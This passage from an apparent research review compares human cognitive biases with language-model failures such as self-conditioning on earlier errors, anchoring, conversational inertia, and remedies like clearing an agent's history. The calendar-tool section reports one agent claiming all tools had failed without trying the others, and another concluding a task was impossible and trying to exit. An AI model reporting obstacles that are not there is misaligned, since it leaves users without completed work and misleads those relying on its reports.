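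The results also do not look much like a mental set. Psychologists have generally thought that a set requires the new problem to resemble the old ones, although *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* describes this as unsettled for short-term sets. GPT-4.1-mini's largest loss after three examples, 63%, came when it switched between two very different tasks, from multiple-choice mathematics to questions about pictures. A set should also matter most when the old and new tasks call for different kinds of thinking, but switching between tasks that required reasoning and tasks that did not hurt performance no more than switching within the same type. For GPT-4.1-mini, changing the answer format did more harm than changing the type of reasoning.

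### Tools that stop working without notice

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applied the logic of card sorting to more realistic work. An agent is a language model run by a program that lets it use tools, such as a calendar search. In the main experiment, each agent handled a series of requests to schedule meetings. It had three groups of calendar tools, A, B and C, that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at any time, and if the agent called a tool from another group, it got just a failure message.

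The experiment used a branching schedule:

1. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25.
2. Ye saved the session and continued it in three ways. In one, A worked again. In another, C worked for the first time. In the third, B went on working, which served as the control.
3. After another 25 turns, the two continuations with a change branched in the same three ways.

All the branches from one session have the same history up to the split, so a consistent difference between them must come from the change of tools. Psychologists can't do this with people, because they can't return a person to an earlier state and test them again under different conditions.

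Ye scored each agent by calculating the share of its calendar calls that went to the working group after each change, then multiplying those shares together. An agent that sends half of its calls to the working group after each of three changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, even if it completes every request. The table therefore also shows how many requests the agents completed between turns 41 and 65, when B kept working or C took over. The last column shows the score after Ye added a switching rule to the prompt.

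| Model | Completed, B still works | Completed, only C works | Score | Score with switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

DeepSeek often kept using one group. In 12 of its 16 sessions, it had settled on B before the change to C, and whenever it then failed to use C, it went back to B, a pattern psychologists call perseveration. In other sessions it never left A. In one of these, A had been failing for 25 turns by turn 41. The model wrote that all the calendar tools had failed, took a meeting time from a different kind of tool and drafted the message, without trying B or C. A had failed for longer than it had worked, so past success explains this persistence poorly. The model could instead have been imitating its own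 earlier turns.

GPT-5.5 kept the same combination of groups throughout only 9% of the periods after a change, compared with 50% for DeepSeek and 66% for the other two models. After the change to C, it hedged by calling all three groups in about half of its turns. The unnecessary calls lowered its score, but it usually finished the work. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller test of six runs, completing 99% of requests after the change to C.

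The same patterns appeared when Ye ran three of the models in a different agent program. The hedging also depended on the tool descriptions. In a separate cloud storage experiment with five tool groups, GPT-5.5 used all five per turn when the descriptions presented the groups as parts of one service, but only 1.15 on average when the descriptions presented them as rival providers.

A clearer failure message did not solve the problem. Ye reran one sequence of changes with messages saying that a tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's score went from 0.06 to 0.05 and DeepSeek's barely changed, although the reruns included only five runs for GPT-5.5 and four for DeepSeek. Similarly, *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* concludes that people who stuck to a learned method on one task could detect the alternative, and that their persistence depended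 on how they understood the problem and how willing they were to explore.

The switching rule required the agent to keep using the tool that had succeeded most recently, move to a different group as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn. DeepSeek's improvement is the better evidence that such a rule can break a mental set. On one sequence of changes, nine of its 16 sessions under the ordinary prompt ended with at most a fifth of calls going to the working group, compared with none under the rule. In one transcript, DeepSeek tried B, then A, then C within a single turn and used only C from then on.

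GPT-5.5's score rose more, from 0.14 to 0.86, but most of that gain probably came from no longer hedging by mixing groups. It had already been completing most requests, and the mixing, which the rule forbade, had kept its score low. Giving up the hedge is useful if extra calls are expensive but risky if tools fail unpredictably.

The rule barely helped MiMo, which failed to use C in a larger share of turns with the rule (44%) than without it (34%). Unlike DeepSeek, MiMo had settled on B in only two of its 16 sessions. It usually mixed A and B, and when both failed in one transcript, it called more of the same tools and never tried C. Its main difficulty was finding the group that worked, rather than abandoning one it had learned to rely on. Ye suggests that such models may need further training or control from outside the model. The two models that gained most from the rule also ranked highest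 on an index of general capability, but four models are too few to show that capability explains their gains.

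## Models imitating their own earlier turns and errors

DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have kept calling failed calendar tools because it treated its own earlier turns as examples to follow. In-context learning makes this plausible, since a model that can pick up a task from a few solved examples can also pick up a pattern, good or bad, from its own replies.

Models can also imitate features of their earlier turns other than the answer or method. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked Gemma 3 models to reason step by step in every turn, but deleted the reasoning from earlier replies to save space. The models stopped reasoning altogether, although the instruction was still in the context. Models may also imitate length. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, new replies became about 25% shorter. They attributed the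 difference to models repeating earlier content when they could see the full replies, but the models may also have matched the length of the replies they could see.

### How a constant error rate compounds

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even when no error influences another. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. For a model that is 99% accurate, the probability of 100 correct steps in a row is:

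0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Sinha and colleagues turn this round to find the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run drops to one half:

steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. When accuracy is already high, a small improvement allows much longer tasks.

Self-conditioning is a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors in the context. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% per step until its first error and 5% afterwards. Over 100 steps, the chance of a flawless run is 0.37 with or without self-conditioning, because the effect can't begin before there is an error. But the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. Self-conditioning therefore matters most in work where later steps can still succeed after an earlier one has gone wrong.

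### The lookup-and-add task

To measure self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues designed a task to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn the user named one or more words, and the model had to add their values to a running total and reply with only the new total. For example, if "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the first total is 57. If the next words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39.

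The main experiments tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with one word per turn. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Self-conditioning can't explain that result, because it depends only on the first error in each run.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, so an early mistake did not make every later turn wrong. Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused the decline. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, controlled what share of them was wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100.

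Both the length of the history and the errors in it lowered accuracy. With an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect. But accuracy fell even in the large models as the share of wrong replies in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues say in one place that size does not reduce self-conditioning and in another that it increases it. Larger models start from a higher accuracy, so a bigger drop doesn't necessarily mean that they imitate their errors more.

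They suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same source as in-context learning, which is that models are trained to produce a likely continuation. The Bayesian account of in-context learning shows how this could work. Imagine that the totals come either from a careful adder, who is wrong 1% of the time, or from a careless one, who is wrong 20% of the time, and that the odds of a careless adder start at 1 to 1,000. Each wrong total multiplies those odds by 20, and each right one multiplies them by about 0.81. After ten turns with three errors, the odds are:

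20³ × 0.81⁷ / 1,000 ≈ 1.8

A predictor that follows Bayes' rule would now give the next total about a 13% chance of being wrong. This is a reasonable prediction about the text, but generating totals from it would make the addition unreliable.

Sinha and colleagues contrast their models with people, who usually improve with practice. They cite no study for this, and their models received no feedback, which is often what makes practice useful. Someone adding numbers for an hour might also get worse from fatigue, but fatigue depends on how much work the person has done, whereas self-conditioning depends on whether the earlier totals are wrong. Seeing someone else's mistakes higher up the page would not normally make a person worse at adding.

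Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures from three benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. However, an agent can also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, and nobody reran these cases with the earlier mistakes removed to check.

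High accuracy on a problem does not always protect a model from the effects of earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on individual problems with and without wrong replies in the context, using 50 attempts at each problem. The rank correlation between the two would be 1 if the wrong replies left the order of problems from easy to hard unchanged. With two wrong replies, it was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that a model like GPT-4.1 can fail on problems it usually solves, while for the other two models, the easier problems mostly stayed easier.

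### Reasoning with a wrong draft in the context

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3's thinking mode, where accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for right answers rather than likely continuations, and the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning did not refer to their earlier totals, so they presumably added up the values again from the beginning. If so, they avoided their earlier errors rather than resisting their influence. Self-conditioning persisted in Gemma 3 models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to.

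Reasoning protects less well when the context contains a complete wrong solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They put one or two wrong drafts into the prompt and told the model to check each one before solving the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

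| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost only a few points, and on some other problem sets they lost none. The smaller open models lost far more, and most still did even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong.

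The drafts affected the structure of the new solutions as well as their accuracy. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Cheng and colleagues represented each attempt as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Attempts made after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than attempts made without it, so the models were reusing part of the draft's structure without copying it in full.

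Most of these drafts came from other models, so a model can imitate a draft in this way without having written it. The same thing happens with a model's own work. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts improved accuracy.

Recognising an error is not always enough to avoid it. In solutions where the model correctly rejected the draft, Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual level. Similarly, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) report in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that models they had trained on artificial errors often repeated a mistake immediately after catching it.

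### Attention to the same place in earlier replies

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, examined attention for signs that models imitate their earlier replies. They tested agents on mazes, games, household tasks and online shopping, and found that each token of a new reply attended disproportionately to the same position in earlier replies. The tenth token, for example, attended to tokens around the tenth position, so a plot of attention shows diagonal lines. Wan and colleagues call this pattern, together with the imitation they associate with it, conversational inertia.

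They measured it by averaging all heads in the final layer and adding up the attention that fell within five tokens of the matching position. As the context grew, the share of attention on the agent's earlier replies rose steadily. The share on the user's messages, which contained the results of the agent's actions, stayed about the same, and the share on the system prompt, which contained the task instructions, fell.

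Longer histories were also associated with lower scores. Across eight environments, Qwen3-8B without reasoning averaged 54.4 with its full history and 64.9 when it could see only the last six rounds. GPT-4o-mini's averages were much closer, at 64.6 and 66.0, and the full history helped it in the household and shopping tasks.

These measurements do not show that the attention caused the worse results, and Wan and colleagues write only that the diagonal pattern is "associated with" imitation. An agent's replies usually follow a fixed format, with a thought first and then an action, so the same position in an earlier reply often holds the same kind of information. Looking up its last move can help a model in a maze go somewhere new. The maze that Wan and colleagues use to illustrate the pattern comes from a model whose replies varied. Attention weights also measure only how much a head takes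 from each position. The effect on the next word depends on what information is there and on what later layers do with it.

Testing whether a model's earlier reply causes later errors requires changing that reply. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this in five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks whose details arrived over several messages. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received all the details at once. In each, they replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the user's later messages again. The replacement improved the final result for about 32% of the replies, worsened it for 11% and made no difference for the rest.

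In Qwen3-14B, the only model whose internal values were examined, the amount of attention a reply received did not show whether replacing it would help or change nothing. How recent a reply was also barely predicted whether it mattered.

In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement led to a better result. That figure probably overstates the influence of single replies. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, all the conversations had gone badly, and when they retested 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 came out the same way in all three runs.

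Li and colleagues avoided this selection by testing nearly 3,000 conversations, both successful and failed, and replacing all the earlier replies at once. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, this fixed 51% of the failures but made 15% of the successes fail. It helped most when the model had to call functions and did harm when it had to write code, probably because later code often builds on earlier code. Filler of the same length as the original replies had the same average effect as the single word, so the content of the replies mattered, not just their length.

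### Carrying forward good and bad reasoning

Earlier replies can help or hurt, so a good reasoner would keep what is right in them and drop what is wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* that models do not make this distinction, and they call this adherence to earlier reasoning contextual inertia. In one of their examples, a user in a hurry can no longer afford a taxi, but the model sticks to its plan of hiring a car and suggests that the user spend time looking for people to share it.

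Researchers split school mathematics problems into several messages. In one version, each message added a fact. In the other, the user began with some wrong facts and corrected them one by one. GPT-4o then rated the similarity between the reasoning in the model's last two replies from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). Most ratings were strong, and their distribution was almost the same whether the conversation ended with a right or a wrong answer.

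This similarity is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. If the last message corrects one number, a right answer should repeat most of the previous working with that number changed, so it will resemble the earlier reply about as closely as a wrong answer does. The three-point scale may be too coarse to show the difference. The measure can still detect some differences, though. After the researchers retrained the models, replies became less similar to what came before in conversations that had previously ended badly, while replies in the other conversations stayed similar.

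Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong final answers by their cause:

- In misleading context, the earlier replies looked correct but led the model astray when new information arrived.
- In a propagated error, an earlier reply was wrong and the model carried the mistake forward.
- In a local reasoning failure, the earlier replies were good and the model went wrong only in the last one.

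Between 70% and 90% of the errors fell into the first two groups. This figure does not apply to all failures in conversation, because the researchers included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it received all the facts together. That excluded many problems on which a model would fail anyway. The figure also depends on GPT-4o's judgement of causes, which nobody checked by replacing the replies it identified as causes.

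### Inherited numbers and new mistakes

When an error propagates, a model reuses an earlier wrong value and may work correctly from there, whereas in self-conditioning it makes new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates the two by scoring several parts of each reply.

Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, had to process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The count depends on the previous reply, whereas the code and the sum depend only on the current record, which Serval calls local processing.

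Without added text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and about 63% of the lines had a wrong count. Local processing showed no clear change, with errors in 0.58% of steps with the block and 0.77% without it. A repetition on another machine gave the same pattern, although its results would also fit a moderate increase in local errors. The added text thus mainly disrupted what the model had to carry over from its own output, though Serval does not explain how.

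In another experiment, Serval changed one count in the model's history, at about step 100, to ten more than the true number. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model continued from the false number and kept adding one correctly. The task required this, since the rules gave the model no other source for the count.

One error therefore did not make the model worse at counting. This fits the example of the careful and careless adders, in which one mistake among a hundred correct answers would barely change the prediction. The result also does not conflict with that of Sinha and colleagues, because adding one is much easier than looking up a value and adding two-digit numbers.

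Performance over a long task can also decline for reasons other than earlier errors. The model missed or falsely reported more duplicates after step 200 than before it. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the error rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These are few errors, but they suggest that distance and the growing number of codes also contributed.

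### Habit, perseveration or imitation

Psychologists have several concepts for repeating past behavior, but none of them predicts self-conditioning. A habit forms when a person repeats an action in the same situation until it needs little thought. If the action is wrong, the person will make the same mistake again. In the lookup-and-add task, the word and the total change every turn, so the models have no single response to repeat, and they make new mistakes at an increasing rate. This isn't perseveration, in which a person repeats a response despite feedback that it is wrong, because the models got no feedback. Nor is it a mental set, in which a person keeps using a familiar method and overlooks a better one, because the task had no better method.

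Contextual inertia comes closer to the human concepts. Keeping to old reasoning after a user has corrected a fact looks like perseveration, and reusing a line of reasoning on slightly changed facts looks like a mental set. A mental set grows out of success, whereas the models kept to bad reasoning as closely as good. This difference may not weaken the comparison, because the conversation often contained no sign that the reasoning was bad, and a person without that information might persist too.

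Imitation predicts more of these results, including the models that stopped reasoning after seeing replies without reasoning, but it also has limits. If models repeated the pattern of their replies, a Yes in the previous turn should make another Yes more likely. Armstrong tested this in 22 open models with pairs of different questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an earlier Yes made a second Yes more likely for every pair, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it did so for only 19% of pairs.

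For some pairs the opposite shift is sensible, since a sport is less likely to be mainly a hobby. But all the models answered the same pairs, so the meaning of the questions can't explain why the models differed so much. In one version of Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt described a helpful assistant instead of a person answering a survey. Training and instructions can therefore reverse the influence of an earlier answer, and a simple tendency to copy doesn't predict that.

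A test with corrected errors would separate the human account from imitation more directly. Suppose a model does the lookup-and-add task with a history in which half of its totals are wrong, and after each wrong one the user gives the right total and the values behind it. For a person, this is practice with feedback, so errors should become rarer as corrections accumulate. If the model imitates its own turns, half of its examples are still wrong, so its next total should be wrong more often than after an error-free history of the same length. Its error rate should also rise with the proportion of wrong totals in the history, even though each was corrected. The nearest existing evidence favours imitation, because most of the models Cheng and colleagues tested did worse with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. But the label did not supply the right answer, and the models saw a single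 draft rather than a long history of corrected replies.

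## Why remedies made for people can fail on models

Psychologists have tested several remedies for the influence of earlier material on people, such as warning them about it, having them argue against their own view, or giving them a break. Each remedy relies on some process in the person. A warning, for example, can only help someone who can correct for the influence. Telling a model that a draft is wrong is a kind of warning, and if the model lacks that process, the warning may fail or may work for another reason. The same is true of the other remedies. Developers can also edit or delete the text a model receives, which nobody can do with a person.

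### Warnings

Warnings often fail to prevent anchoring in people. In 1996 experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, people found it hard to avoid the influence of an unrelated number even after a warning. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later found that warnings and incentives do help when people start from a number they thought of themselves. For instance, someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100°C and know that the answer is lower. People adjust from such a number deliberately, so more effort takes them further from it. A number that someone else supplies may instead affect which facts come to mind, and people don't notice this.

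A warning about an anchor adds text to the model's context but doesn't remove the anchor. It weakens the anchor's effect only if the model has learned in training to give less weight to anchors it is warned about.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using 62 questions from a prediction game. For a question about the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday afternoon, the basic prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and other versions added a player's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. In all but 11 of 162 comparisons, the models' answers differed in the same direction as the added hints. Telling the models to ignore the hints, to reason step by step or to reflect on their answers did not solve the problem.

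Some of these hints were useful evidence, however. Another question asked for a share price and gave the previous week's low or high, and a model that ignored that number might forecast worse. The experiment therefore doesn't separate anchoring from sensible use of information, but it does show that an instruction to ignore a number may not stop a model from using it.

Other warnings had similar results. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed its essays despite an instruction not to rely on the previous task, and most of the smaller reasoning models did worse with a wrong draft even when told it was wrong. The main exception is in Takenami and colleagues' negotiations, where o1 resisted a high opening price better after a warning. The warning described that specific tactic, and o1 could reason about it before making an offer.

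Huang and colleagues, who built the SynAnchors questions, tried a more general request on two small models, adding "Interpret the question carefully and think cautiously" to the prompt. The share of anchored questions went from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 40% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B. With about 100 questions per model, these changes amount to only a few questions, so the request probably made no difference. It also didn't mention the anchor, so the experiment tested the effect of asking for general care rather than of giving a warning.

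### Considering the opposite

Specific requests reduce bias in people more than general ones do. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people evaluate studies of the death penalty. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did little, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite made their evaluations less biased. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer reported a similar result for anchoring. Car experts who gave reasons why a suggested price might be wrong were less influenced by it when they valued the car.

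This remedy relies on bringing neglected facts to mind. A model can do something similar without any insight into its own bias, because whatever it writes before its answer becomes part of the context. If it writes down reasons for a low figure, a low answer becomes more likely. But a prompt that asks for a single number leaves the model no room to write those reasons.

The remedy that worked best for Huang and colleagues comes close to this. They told the model to work out its own criteria for the answer, as if it had no reference value. The model reasoned for up to 128 tokens before giving a final answer. In Llama, this lowered the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7%. All of the improvement came from the two-step questions, in which the model first classifies the answer as above or below the anchor. The number of anchored questions fell from 23 of 60 to 11 of 58 in that group,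 but rose from 11 of 38 to 13 of 39 among questions that followed an irrelevant number.

In Qwen, the overall share hardly changed, at 40.8%, because a fall from 43.3% to 34.5% on two-step questions offset a rise from 35% to 50% on questions with irrelevant numbers. The prompt's wording may explain the rise. Comparing an answer with 2,500 gives the model a reference value, but reading about 939 socks does not, and the prompt may have made the socks seem relevant. More variable answers could also have raised the share on irrelevant numbers, since that measure ignores the direction of a shift.

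Another option is to show the model an opposing hint instead of asking it to think of one. Lou and Sun found that models were less biased when they received hints from several angles. In the Ottawa example, this could mean giving both the 60°F and the 76°F predictions. The two numbers must lie on either side of a sensible answer, though. If Sunday is likely to reach 80°F, both pull the estimate down.

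Kraishan tried having models restate the anchor before they answered. Anchoring fell on all five items, although DeepSeek-V3 moved the other way. Five items are too few to settle the matter. If restating the anchor did nothing, the chance that all five would still move in the same direction, up or down, is:

2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625

This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so even a perfectly consistent result would not pass a simple two-sided test. Some evidence also points the other way. Huang and colleagues found that the anchor came up less often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions where it had little effect. Mentioning an anchor may strengthen it, or an anchor that is already affecting the model may be more likely to come up.

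### A second look

People can often improve an estimate by guessing twice and taking the average. In a 2008 study, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a second guess three weeks later gave about a third. Averaging helps because the two guesses contain partly different errors, and waiting probably makes the errors differ more because people forget their first answer.

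When a model reconsiders an answer within the same conversation, its context still contains the anchor and its first answer, marked as its own. Huang and colleagues showed each model its answer and asked it to rethink and give a more accurate one. The share of questions that showed anchoring rose from 34.7% to 38.4% in Llama and from 40% to 48% in Qwen. Most of Qwen's increase came from the two-step questions, where the number that showed anchoring rose from 26 to 33 of 60.

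Self-checks did not fix self-conditioning either. In the lookup-and-add task, Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total in every turn and, if necessary, recalculate it from the whole history. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in the early turns, but the checks used up the context window faster, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3's thinking mode hardly improved. It had not been self-conditioning before, and it sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks. Recalculating a long total is at least as hard as the original task, so a model that makes mistakes in the task will probably also make them in the checks.

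*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a version of the second look on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model gave five estimates in a single reply, each with a weight, instead of one estimate. GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen birdwatcher and judged how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when giving one estimate, while its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

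The experiments covered anchoring, hindsight and three other kinds of biased judgement. Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, and 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum Jhang had set for a meaningful difference, and it was an increase in error in gpt-oss-120b. In a later experiment with problems that Bayes' rule can solve exactly, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for unweighted estimates. When a model writes five estimates in one reply, each can depend on those before it, so they are more like five guesses made by one person within a minute than guesses made by five people.

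Developers can avoid this by getting each estimate in a separate call, but averaging still leaves part of the error if every call contains the anchor. Suppose the anchor raises estimates by b on average, and individual estimates also vary at random with standard deviation s. The typical error of an average of n estimates is then:

√(b² + s²/n)

If b is 20 and s is 30, the typical error is about 36 for one estimate and 22 for the average of nine. Averaging more estimates reduces the error further, but never below 20. The developer can remove the rest only by leaving the anchor out of the calls.

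Experiments with repeated sampling fit this. *The Illusion of Rationality* replicated an anchoring experiment in negotiations between frontier models and found strong anchoring at temperatures 0 and 1, so more varied answers did not remove it. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B produce several totals in each turn and kept the most common one, but this helped only slightly and much less than spending the same number of tokens on step-by-step reasoning. A majority vote improved accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but there the attempts were independent and did not build on an earlier draft.

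### Breaks and accountability

Breaks often help people who are stuck on a problem. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod reviewed 117 studies in 2009 and found a positive effect on average. One explanation is that people forget misleading ideas during the break. This fits experiments by Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship around 1990, in which breaks helped people who had seen misleading clues.

Waiting does not help a model, because the text in its context does not fade. Adding unrelated text instead is risky. Short neutral sentences weakened priming in GPT-2 Large, but blocks of irrelevant text made Qwen3-8B lose count in Serval's ledger task. The closest equivalent to a helpful break is deleting the misleading text.

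Accountability means expecting to justify a judgement to someone else. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. It works best when people don't know what their audience thinks and learn before committing themselves that they will have to justify their judgement. If they learn afterwards, they tend to defend what they have already said. Pressure can also backfire, as it did when Luchins told schoolchildren that their water-jar test would affect their grades.

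The process depends on caring what the audience will think. A model could respond to a described audience without caring, because its training text contains many examples of people writing more carefully for critical readers. The remedy trials don't test this. Huang and colleagues did not include an audience, and Lou and Sun left it out of their prompt template because their questions needed only a number. A useful test would be to tell a model, either before or after it first answers, that an expert with unknown views will question its answer. If the human account holds, the model should become more open to correction when told before it answers and more stubborn when told after.

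### Hiding, relabelling and starting again

A model told to ignore information still has it in its context unless the information is deleted. Jhang cites research on bias and sycophancy that also distinguishes between ignoring information and deleting it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) applies this distinction to models that grade texts, whose scores can be influenced by scores from earlier rounds. It tests warning the model and having it reason step by step, but describes removing the earlier scores as the direct way to keep the model from seeing them.

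Sinha and colleagues showed that removing text can reduce self-conditioning. In the lookup-and-add task, they gave Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it received, the longer it worked without an error. The task suits this remedy because the latest total contains everything from earlier turns that the next step requires. If that total is wrong, however, the error still carries over into later totals.

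Starting again goes further, because the user sends everything relevant in one message in a new conversation and the model has no earlier replies to imitate. This can work even for long tasks if the model reasons well. When Sinha and colleagues put all the additions in a single message, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. But someone has to decide what belongs in the new message, and copying a wrong assumption into it brings the error back.

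Hiding a model's earlier answer can also leave the model more easily swayed by bad advice, as happened in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. Relabelling keeps the answer but changes who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting a model's answer in the user's message when asking the model how confident it is.

The researchers tested this using expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted answers into ten bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If a model is 90% confident in the answers in a band and 60% of them are right, the gap is 30 points. Relabelling reduced the error by an average of 10 to 26 points in six open models, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, and by 8 to 11 points in GPT-5.2.

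These figures probably overstate the benefit for everyday use. The models rated all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong. Because the models were overconfident on average, almost anything that lowered their confidence in every option would have improved the score, even if it didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Relabelling also changes only the model's stated confidence, so a wrong answer stays wrong unless someone acts on the lower figure.

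### Clearing an agent's history

Agents that use tools over many rounds build up long histories. Wan and colleagues compared four ways of handling them in the eight environments where they had measured inertia. The first showed the agent its full history, and the second showed it only the last six rounds. The third, periodic clearing, let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to the latest one. The fourth also cleared the history periodically, but a model summarised it each time and the agent kept the summaries.

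| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing | Clearing with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Periodic clearing and the six-round window show an agent about the same amount of history on average, but clearing did better in all three models, though only slightly in Llama. A maze experiment suggests why. The researchers began the history with four moves (right, left, right, left) that made no progress. The agent then scored 3.1 with the six-round window and 32.8 with periodic clearing.

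The four bad moves soon dropped out of the six-round window, but by then the agent had probably copied them and could go on copying its own copies. Cutting the history to one round stops this copying. Keeping more rounds at each clearing gave worse results in Qwen3-8B, with averages of 67.1 for three rounds, 62.1 for six and 60.7 for eleven. This comparison is harder to interpret because keeping more rounds also lengthens the average history.

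Clearing the history can also remove information that an agent needs. An agent searching a house, for example, will search the same places again if it has no record of where it has looked. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on household tasks with its full history and 54.5 with periodic clearing. In online shopping, its score fell from 45.5 to 39.8.

The best amount of history varied even among household tasks. Wan and colleagues ran 50 of them 16 times each with Qwen3-8B. Periodic clearing beat the six-round window by at least 30 percentage points in nine tasks, and the window won by at least that much in one. Tasks with many dependent steps benefited from the longer history that an agent has just before a clearing. In one task where the window did better, the agent with periodic clearing, which kept up to 12 rounds, got an unexpected result, apparently decided that the task was impossible, and kept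 trying to exit until the next clearing.

### How summaries and notes bring errors back

Summaries that replace an agent's full history can preserve mistakes along with useful information. Wan and colleagues tested this on 128 difficult research questions that required web browsing. An agent that kept only summaries each time its history was cleared answered before its step limit in 63.7% of cases, compared with 29.3% for an agent that kept nothing. But only 37.4% of its early answers were right, compared with 56.0% for the other agent. Their overall scores were similar, at 27.7 and 25.0.

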